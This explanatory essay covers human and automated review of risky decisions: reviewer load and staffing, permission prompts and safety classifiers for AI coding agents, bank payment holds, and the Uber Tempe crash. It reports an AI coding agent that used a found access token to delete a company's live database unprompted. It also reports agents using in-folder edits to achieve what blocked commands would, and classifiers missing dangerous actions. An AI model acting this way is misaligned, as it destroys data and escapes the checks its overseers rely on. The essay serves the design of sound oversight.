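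In a batch of 500 correct and 500 faulty recommendations, this means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The detailed trace is therefore worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

That figure depends on half of the recommendations being wrong. If p is the share that are wrong, the break-even ratio is

15 × (1 − p) ÷ p

If 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, a miss would have to be 285 times as bad as a false alarm to justify showing the overseer the detailed trace.

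Not all models reacted this way. Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarm rate rose from 58% without a trace to 96% with the most elaborate trace, which also contained a false claim to have verified the requirement that a faulty recommendation broke. The rates for two Anthropic models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant in each customer review greatly reduced false alarms for all five models, but in the three most affected, false alarms still rose as the trace became longer and more detailed.

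Sending only low-confidence rejections to a person would not work with Qwen3-Next-80B, whose average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. It would work better with Gemma-3-27B, whose confidence was almost 16 points lower when it was wrong.

We can learn little from the study about errors that are hard to find, because a careful overseer could detect every error it included. The study also doesn't show whether the overseer and the model it checks would miss the same errors. Vaccaro and colleagues, discussing their own automated checks, warn that even models from different families may make similar errors. Before relying on a second model, an operator can test for this by giving it cases that the first model got wrong and counting how many it catches.

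## How many cases a reviewer can judge

A person can't check every case a classifier handles, as a second model can, so the operator has to choose which cases the person sees. A common method uses two thresholds. The system acts automatically on cases that score above the upper threshold, lets those below the lower one pass, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

The cost rule gives both thresholds once we include the burden of a review. Suppose again that a missed scam does 20 units of harm and a wrong block does 10. We count each review as 1 unit of harm, and assume that the reviewer is always right and that a scammer can do no harm while the reviewer decides. If p is the probability that a call is a scam, a review is better than letting the call through when 20p > 1, and better than blocking it when 10(1 − p) > 1, so the reviewer should get the calls with a probability between 5% and 90%.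 If the reviewer misjudges 10% of scams and 10% of honest calls, the range shrinks to between about 11% and 73%, because reviewing a fairly clear case then does more harm than it prevents.

### What another review adds

If every error is equally bad, a perfect reviewer who checks a case that has probability p of being positive prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average. That is one error for every two reviews at a probability of 0.5, but one for every 20 at 0.95. Muric and Minton conclude that the operator should start with the cases closest to 0.5 and work outwards, so each additional review prevents fewer errors on average than the one before.

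How soon further review stops helping depends on how the scores are distributed. In Muric and Minton's simulations of 10,000 cases, when equal numbers of scores clustered near 0 and near 1, reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 score of about 0.93 at best. Reaching the same F1 took less review when most scores were high and much more when most were low.

Muric and Minton also tried the method on a real program that judges whether two database records describe the same thing. Most of its scores were extreme. F1 exceeded 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to a reviewer, and approached 0.99 with just under 5%, so the extra reviews added very little. But they didn't have the correct answers for these records. They calculated F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers perfect, so an overconfident program could produce equally high figures while making many errors that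 nobody reviews.

A fixed range of scores also doesn't account for what the reviewer is good at. In research on **learning to defer**, a program is trained to recognise which cases a person would judge better. Muric and Minton trace its history. In 2008, Bartlett and Wegkamp gave classifiers the option of not deciding, for a set penalty. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) separated the program that makes predictions from the rule for whether to use them, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) found that a rule based on a neural network's own confidence works quite well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then trained the classifier and the deferral rule together. Later researchers extended this to several experts with different strengths, and proved that finding the best combination is computationally very hard in general, even for simple classifiers.

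### Actions that need a person at any score

Irreversibility changes the upper threshold so much that a score may no longer be enough to justify acting without review. Suppose a program is about to delete the only copy of a company's customer records. If we count the burden of a review as 1 unit and the harm of a wrong deletion as 100,000, the program should act alone only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 100,000.

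A classifier can easily produce a score of 99.999%, but the operator would need about 300,000 similar cases without a single error to be 95% confident that the error rate is as low as the score implies, and few operators have that many. It is more sensible to send every such deletion to a person, whatever the score. This only works if the action can safely wait, which is usually true of a deletion but not of a rejected take-off. The list of actions sent for review also has to be short, or the reviewer will run out of time.

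### When accuracy falls with load

Reviewers tend to make more mistakes when they have more to do. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, model a program that examines a batch of cases and refers some of them to a person for a final decision. The person's sensitivity and false positive rate depend on w, the number of cases referred. For each case, the program calculates

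referral index = expected loss if the program decides − expected loss if the person decides at load w

Kaza and colleagues prove that for any number of cases w, the program should refer the w cases with the highest index. The program repeats the calculation for every possible w and chooses the w that reduces the total loss most.

The test used a simulated radar screen. Participants had two minutes per round to classify objects as hostile or harmless by following a decision tree. Anyone who followed the tree correctly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of harmless ones. The program used a simpler tree, which caught 81% of hostile objects and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones.

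In the first experiment, participants received between 6 and 15 objects per round. Their results roughly fit a simple model in which a person needs 12 seconds per object and finishes ten, and the computer labels the rest by coin toss. With 15 objects, sensitivity falls to about 75% and the false positive rate rises to 20%. The person is then worse than the program on both measures, despite being better on every object they examine. If the penalty is 12 for a miss and 8 for a false alarm, as in the second experiment, an object with a 10% probability of being hostile is worth referring to the person when they have ten objects but not when they have 15.

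Much of this decline comes from deciding the unfinished objects by coin toss. If the program classified those five objects instead, sensitivity would be about 85% and the false positive rate 9%. Overloading a reviewer therefore does much less damage when the system has a sensible default for cases the reviewer doesn't finish in time.

The second experiment, with 14 valid participants, compared the referral index with a policy that referred seven of 30 objects at random. The index produced significantly lower losses, but random referral is a weak baseline. Simulations also tested a stronger policy that chose cases by the index but always referred the same number. It did almost as well as the policy that varied the number, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right cases.

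Real reviewers may cope less well than these results suggest, because Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks. This removed ten of the 28 people in the first experiment.

### Why live review needs idle staff

Live alerts also arrive at unpredictable times. Suppose a phone network raises two alerts a minute on average and each takes a reviewer 30 seconds. This adds up to exactly one person's work, but some alerts will arrive while the reviewer is busy, and at other times the reviewer will have none to review. If an alert is lost when nobody is free, because the call carries on without review, a single reviewer will miss half of the alerts.

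Telephone engineers use the **Erlang loss formula** to work out how many lines an exchange needs, and it applies equally well to reviewers. If n is the number of reviewers and a is the average number of alerts per minute times the minutes each one takes, the share of alerts lost is

B = (aⁿ ÷ n!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aⁿ ÷ n!)

Here a = 2 × 0.5 = 1.

| Reviewers | Alerts lost | Time each reviewer is busy |
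|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 31% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 25% |

With four reviewers, each is idle three-quarters of the time. Reviewers can only answer at once if they are often free, so this idle time is not waste. Larger centres need proportionally less of it. A centre that handles ten times as many alerts needs 17 reviewers, not 40, to keep losses near 1.3%.

The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any free reviewer can take any alert, and that lost alerts don't come back. Handling times can vary in any way, as long as the average is right. Independent arrivals are the most doubtful assumption, because a scam operation may call thousands of people at once. Such bursts cause more alerts to be lost.

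Stored mail would wait in a queue instead. Under standard queueing assumptions, two reviewers could judge every message after an average wait of about 10 seconds. One reviewer would fall behind during the day but could catch up overnight if fewer messages arrived then.

When staff are limited, a more sensitive classifier can give worse results on live calls. Suppose the phone network's 1,094 flagged calls arrive over four hours, and four reviewers who never tire or make a mistake spend 30 seconds on each. They lose about 13% of the alerts and get to 83 of the 95 flagged scams. If the network lowers its threshold to flag 98 scams, as in the earlier example of sceptical reviewers, the total number of flagged calls rises to about 2,860. The same reviewers then lose 47% of the alerts and get to only 52 scams.

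### Permission requests from coding agents

Many people know this problem from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. An agent may stop to ask whether it can delete a file, install a program or send data over the internet. The user can take as long as they like to answer, but the agent does nothing useful until they do, and the user may face hundreds of requests a day.

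Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97%. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that these users were careless, just as it doesn't for the Durham police officers who often followed their program.

A test with known answers is more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous request at random. The testers also had no projects of their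 own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people usually are at work.

Working developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who supervise coding agents, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code does not seem to carry over to commands. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). The survey relied on volunteers' own reports and can't show what caused the difference.

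Besides fatigue, a lack of information can lead to poor reviews. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request did not give enough information. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file it runs could contain any instructions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

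Approving a whole plan could replace many small requests and give the user something easier to judge. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Plan approval also comes too early to catch some errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of errors in 95 failed agent runs. The model attributed 37 failures to setting the task or choosing what to do, and 34 to carrying out an operation. A person who had seen only the plan would probably miss those 34.

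### Classifiers that decide when to ask

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a classifier answer most permission requests. Anthropic's "auto mode" immediately allows harmless operations, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse. A classifier judges the rest in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, then a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

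In Anthropic's first published results, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, which would mean 850 interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions if a person had to review every flag. Adding the slower second-stage model reduced this to 0.4%, or 40 blocked actions, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

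OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions inside a restricted area called a sandbox, and a second agent reviews requests to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect on the user's workload with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 need review. The reviewing agent approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of those and asks the user about the other three. The user answers three requests instead of 720.

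Error rates depend heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real actions by employees' agents | 17% (of 52) | 0.4% (of 10,000) |
| Anthropic: commands shown to the paid testers | 11% (of 1,053) | not reported |
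| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overeager actions, real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% denied |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Anthropic's first estimate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues say their figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. Their test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

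They also found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project folder. Agents sometimes used such edits to do what a dangerous command would have done. When these actions are included, auto mode missed 81%.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* says that screening that adapts to risk is the only approach claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue, and that no commercial product uses it. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems seem to fit the description, and both were in use before the paper appeared in May 2026. It is less clear that they deliver high security, given the results on ambiguous tasks.

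The designer still has to choose who makes the final decision after the classifier blocks a command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, but testers had refused only 137 of those 937. If the system had asked them to confirm each block, and they had answered as before, 800 dangerous commands would have run. A specific warning might have made them more careful, but nobody tested this.

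The testers would also have added little as an extra check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the share detected from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A blocked agent usually looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Claude Code returns to ordinary permission requests after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI says that Codex stops work after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, and that it reports timeouts separately because a late answer does not prove that an action is unsafe. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere. The user keeps final authority over these actions but has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to exercise it.

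### Can more review make a system less safe?

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more cases to an overloaded reviewer lets more danger through. The paper combines a small set of measurements with a model of fatigue.

Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents as safe, needing approval or dangerous enough to block, choosing mostly difficult cases. A language model scored the risk of the less obvious ones. Its scores were so unreliable on the difficult cases that avoiding every miss meant referring practically all the safe actions for review too. Three simulated reviewers, all played by a language model, agreed only moderately about the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These results are measurements, but they rely on one person's labels and don't include any human reviewers.

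The effect of fatigue comes from a formula. After ℓ reviews, a reviewer with capacity C catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan combined the measured risk scores with a formula for the reviewer's accuracy. Accuracy is 100% for the first C cases, then falls by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is referred |
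|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The formula includes no recovery, so breaks don't help the reviewer. Also, two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, far more than in ordinary work. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to where a real operator should set the threshold.

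The general argument is still plausible. The staffing example above gives a similar result without fatigue, because reviewers run out of time. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in a session, although they caught only about 17% at the start, not the 100% that Turan assumes. More referrals help as long as the reviewer can give each one proper attention, and that limit has to be measured for each job.

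### Does asking less often mean less oversight?

A careful person who approves every command may well have more control than someone who sees three in 10,000. Anthropic acknowledges that a 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards for users who actually check each action, and it still recommends personally reviewing important changes to live systems. A user who sees fewer requests also has fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task.

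But a request gives the user control only if they consider their answer. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This supports making fewer requests, but users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption.

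A better test would randomly assign users to receive frequent or rare requests and add harmless imitations of dangerous actions to their normal work. These imitations would have to be rare, since people behave differently when they expect danger, and should include actions that the classifier misses or never sees. The main result would be the share of imitations that either the person or the classifier stops.

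Researchers would also need to know how many refusals were justified. A 3% refusal rate could mean that users stopped every dangerous action or that they refused 3% of actions at random. Independent experts could judge a sample of refusals and approvals without knowing what the users had decided.

The time users spend on each decision would help explain the results. Someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it. A long delay is weaker evidence that the user did read it, because they may have been doing something else.

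Anthropic has published a seeded test and an overall refusal rate, but not the share of refusals that were justified or the time per decision. Its test compared the classifier with people who received a request for every action, so it doesn't show how well people judge the few that a classifier would leave them. The early-session results suggest that making requests rare won't be enough, since testers who had seen few requests still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The content of a request may matter as much as its frequency. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve several risky types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

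## Delays and partial actions that keep an error recoverable

Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and the classifier that did better still missed some. If nobody can make the classifier or the reviewer accurate enough in the time available, the designer can change the action instead, so that a wrong decision can still be undone. Designers have four main devices for this:

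- A **hold** delays the action while more evidence or a person's judgment arrives. For example, a bank keeps back a payment and rings the customer.
- A **weaker first action** does less harm if it turns out to be wrong. A phone network can label a call instead of blocking it.
- A **restorable state** lets the action go ahead but keeps whatever is needed to reverse it, as a computer's recycle bin does.
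- An **exemption** puts certain cases out of the system's reach, as the American rules do for most calls to 911.

Exempting some cases from blocking prevents wrongful blocks but lets more harmful cases through, and it doesn't make either error recoverable. For example, a phone network that never blocks emergency calls also connects hoax ones. An exemption makes sense when a wrongful block is far worse than a missed harmful case and fraudsters can't easily pass off harmful cases as exempt.

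### Why banks struggle to get the money back

In **authorised push payment (APP) fraud**, a fraudster persuades someone to send money from their own account, for instance by posing as the bank's security team. The victim enters the right password and confirms the payment, so identity checks don't stop it. British bank transfers usually arrive within seconds, so the fraudster has often moved most of the money on by the time the victim's bank asks the receiving bank to freeze it.

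The type of scam affects how much money a bank can still save. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), based on data from British banks, romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025. A bank that holds the fourth payment is too late to stop the first three but can still stop the rest. Purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, averaged only 1.5 payments, so the bank often has just one chance to stop the loss.

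### The British rules on delay and reimbursement

British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take up to four business days over a suspicious one. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. The delay must last no longer than necessary. The bank must establish its grounds by the end of the next business day, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) notes.

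The suspicion needs an objective basis in fact. The FCA says an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious and only gives the bank a reason to start asking questions. A classifier's flag would therefore probably not justify a four-day hold if it was raised merely because the payment differs from the customer's habits.

Some firms asked what to do if four days pass and they have the same suspicion but no new information. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the terms on which a bank can refuse a payment. The bank still has to pay or refuse, so it needs a default for when the delay runs out.

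A separate rule, in force since 7 October 2024, requires banks to reimburse most victims of APP fraud up to £85,000. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities who pay from one British account to another and claim within 13 months. Banks can deduct an excess of £100 and can reject customers who took too little care. The UK is the only country with such a requirement, according to Seers's report for Reuters.

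| Data | Lost to APP fraud | Returned to victims |
|---|---|---|
| UK Finance, 2024 | £484.0m | £271.7m (56%) |
| UK Finance, 2025 | £576.4m | £354.3m (61%) |
| Payment Systems Regulator, claims within the rule, October 2024 to March 2026 | about £359m | £316m (88%) |

The last row uses the regulator's data from PSR (2026), with the loss calculated from the PSR's percentage. Its reimbursement rate is higher because the UK Finance figures include payments that the rule does not cover, such as transfers abroad. The 88% still understates how fully banks meet their obligations, because the PSR counts the excess and any amount above £85,000 as part of the loss.

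The rule moves much of the loss to the banks, which can act to prevent future scams. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation commissioned by the regulator, estimates that losses over Faster Payments, the main instant transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule began.

This finding and the 19% rise in the UK Finance figures for 2025 could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. UK Finance attributes the discrepancy to how the two sets of figures were compiled and warns that data based on transaction dates are incomplete. Someone who paid into a fake investment fund in 2025 may not have realised it was a scam yet, while UK Finance's 2025 total includes older scams that victims discovered late.

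Neither finding shows what the longer holds achieved. The two rules came into force 23 days apart, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate their effects.

### What a hold costs honest customers

Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of £2,000 each, of which 100 are going to fraudsters. If it let them all through, the victims would lose £200,000. If the delay does £10 of harm to each of the other 900 customers, the holds do £9,000 of harm. Leaving aside staff costs, the holds are worthwhile if the bank persuades at least five of the 100 victims to stop.

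But the harm to honest customers may be very uneven. If 1% of them lose a £5,000 deposit because the payment was late, the harm rises by £45,000, and the bank has to persuade 27 victims instead of five.

Under the British rules, the bank owes the customer any interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not compensation for wider losses, such as a missed investment. A bank that pays for most missed scams but for little of the harm from wrong holds has a reason to hold too many payments. The legal test of reasonable grounds is the main protection against this.

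Firms that responded to the FCA's consultation had a similar worry about online purchases. If a payment is delayed, the merchant may think the customer has cancelled and not send the goods, even though the money arrives days later. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) reports that stronger fraud controls appear to have made some payments more difficult, but it finds limited evidence of serious wider harm. This is somewhat reassuring, though a customer who misses a deadline may never report it to anyone who collects such evidence.

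### Whether a pause changes the customer's mind

In the example, whether the holds are worthwhile depends on how many victims the bank persuades. Real figures on this are hard to interpret.

Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, staff in British bank branches learn to recognise signs of fraud and call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers waiting outside in their van.

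UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025 from about 12,000 emergency calls, or roughly £4,900 per call. The figure doesn't measure how many customers would have changed their minds anyway, but the roofing case illustrates how a pause can work, by giving people outside the fraudster's control time to get involved.

A customer who trusts the fraudster may not listen to the bank. Respondents told the FCA that if the bank refused the payment, such a customer could make it through another bank. They wanted to use the delay both to investigate and to talk the customer out of the payment, and the FCA confirmed that the rules do not prevent this.

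Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a much shorter pause on Android phones. If a user opens a participating banking app while sharing the screen during a call with a number that is not in their contacts, the phone shows a warning with a button that ends the call and stops the screen sharing. The user has to wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google intends this delay to break the sense of urgency that scammers create.

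Google began the pilot in Britain with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. Google later extended it to most major British banks and, from December 2025, to some apps in the United States. The warning depends on three facts about what the phone is doing, so it works without analyzing the conversation.

Google says thousands of people in the British pilot hung up on calls that might have cost them money. We can't work out a success rate without knowing how many warnings were shown and what share of the calls that triggered them were scams. The call also stays connected during the 30-second pause, so the scammer can use that time to explain the warning away. To measure what the pause adds, Google could randomly show some users the same warning without the pause.

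The pause does so little harm that even a low success rate might justify it. Suppose only one paused session in 1,000 involves a scam, with £5,000 at stake, and the pause stops one scam in ten. It then saves an average of 50p per paused session and takes half a minute, which is worthwhile for anyone who values their time at less than £60 an hour.

People might take less notice of warnings if they expect a refund. The PSR sees no sign that customers have become significantly less cautious, and banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But that percentage depends on how strictly banks apply the standard, so it is only indirect evidence of how customers behave.

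### Live television and livestreams

Broadcasters can send out live television several seconds late, so that a producer watching the original can cut the sound or picture before an obscenity reaches the audience. Viewers hardly notice the delay, and it does little harm because they don't have to reply, whereas the same delay on a phone call would make conversation almost impossible.

Most livestreams reach viewers without a delay for review. Many streamers answer comments as they arrive, so a long delay would spoil part of the experience. Staffing is a bigger obstacle. A television channel needs one producer for each programme, but a large platform carries far more streams than its employees could watch.

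In March 2019, a gunman attacking a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed on Facebook for 17 minutes. According to Facebook, the first user report arrived 12 minutes after the stream ended. A ten-second delay would have made no difference, because nobody at the company was watching. Facebook later argued against delaying live videos, partly because this would also delay the user reports it relied on. A platform could delay only the streams a classifier flags, but it would still need enough reviewers to judge them before the delay ran out.

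### When an AI agent deletes a database

Companies can use similar safeguards for AI agents that work on their computer systems. A trial run lists what a command would change without changing anything. A snapshot is a copy of the data from before the change, and it helps only if the agent can't delete it. With delayed deletion, the system marks data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed time. Separate credentials give the agent access only to what it needs for its task.

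In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Abdelwahab, an employee of the database's host, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion command directly to Railway's servers. Nobody had told it to delete a database, but it treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access.

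If a person deleted data through Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours. The agent used an older API that deleted data immediately. Railway had a delay that would have made recovery easy, but had not applied it to every way of deleting data.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained that a single command could delete the data and its backups without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Abdelwahab writes that the command made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway kept separate copies elsewhere in case of a disaster. PocketOS had been rebuilding what it could by hand before Railway eventually recovered all the data.

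Delayed deletion would have been the most direct of the available ways to keep the data recoverable, because Crane was already writing about the loss within about a day. A token with narrower permissions could have prevented this deletion, but it would not protect against an agent that has to delete some data as part of its job and picks the wrong data. A confirmation question might have achieved little, since an agent that can send a deletion command can usually also send "yes". Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours.

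A 48-hour window helps only if somebody notices the loss in time, which is unlikely for an archive that staff open once a quarter. Some data should be removed quickly, for example because it is illegal to keep. The company can hide such data from users immediately and restrict access to its own copy, but it may not be allowed to keep that copy for long.

None of these ways of restoring data helps once information has left the system. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, the company can't make the recipient forget it. After a password leaks, the company can replace it to prevent further use, but it can't take back anything an intruder has already copied. The protection has to come before the message leaves. An agent can write drafts for a person to send, or the mail server can hold outgoing messages for a minute so that the user can cancel them.

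### The one-second hold in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a delay that made things worse.

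Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. They had some reason to worry about sudden braking, since another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months. The NTSB does not say that braking caused these collisions.

The engineers therefore programmed a hold called "action suppression". If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a very abrupt change in braking, the software withheld braking for one second. During that second it would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the hold began.

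| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The software did not expect her to enter the car's path. |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. |
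| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The software classified her as a bicycle in the car's path. It was too late to steer around her, and the hold began. |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The hold ended. An alert sounded, and the software planned to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator took control of the steering wheel. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the hold began. Stopping in that distance required braking at about 8.4 m/s², which was above the software's limit. But the police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop in roughly 21 metres. Without the hold, the car might just have stopped in time if the brakes had worked at full force immediately, but real brakes take a moment to respond, so a low-speed collision would have been more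 likely.

When the hold ended, only about 3.5 metres were left, and even full braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph. The software had used up most of the distance in which the car could have prevented the death or made it less likely.

Even after the hold, the system would not have braked hard. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe. The system could therefore use the extra second to confirm an emergency and still not brake hard.

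Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its emergency braking system would have responded if Uber's software had not switched it off while the software was driving. In 17 of 20 simulated versions of the woman's movements, the car avoided her, partly because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The Volvo system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only slightly before Uber's hold began. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors, so real results might have been worse.

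The crash also had causes other than the hold. The software had detected the woman more than four seconds earlier, but each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her movement and started predicting her path again. It also could not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk unless it had consistently classified them as pedestrians.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She had looked down for five of the last six seconds, and if she had been attentive, she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The investigators also criticised Uber for failing to protect against people's tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so emergencies there must have been rare, and people often miss rare events.

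A weaker first action would have been better than a hold. If the car had braked at 5 m/s² during the second the software spent checking the hazard, and then at full force, it would have hit the woman at about 23 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time brakes take to respond. If the alarm had been false, the car would have lost about 11 mph and could have continued, with less risk from the traffic behind than in an emergency stop. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

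### When a hold helps

A hold helps only if the state stays recoverable while it lasts and better judgment arrives before it ends. In terms of time, this means

time until better judgment arrives ≤ length of the hold < time until the harm is irreversible

In Tempe, the harm became irreversible within a fraction of a second. The operator had no alert, and even with one, she would probably have needed about a second to look up, understand the situation and brake. Changing the length of the hold could not have fixed this. When a person needs more time to judge than is left, the designer has to let the machine act at once, preferably with a weaker action, or make it detect the danger earlier.

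A bank is in a much better position because the money can't leave the account during the hold, so the bank controls when the loss becomes irreversible, as Railway does when it delays a deletion. But the hold fails if nobody contacts the customer, or if the customer sends the fraudster money from another bank.

The average response time can make a hold look more effective than it is. If reviewers need 20 seconds on average but one answer in ten takes longer than a minute, a 30-second hold will end without an answer in at least 10% of cases. Before introducing the hold, the operator should measure how long the slowest answers take and how soon harm occurs in the fastest cases, because in those cases the outcome depends on the default.
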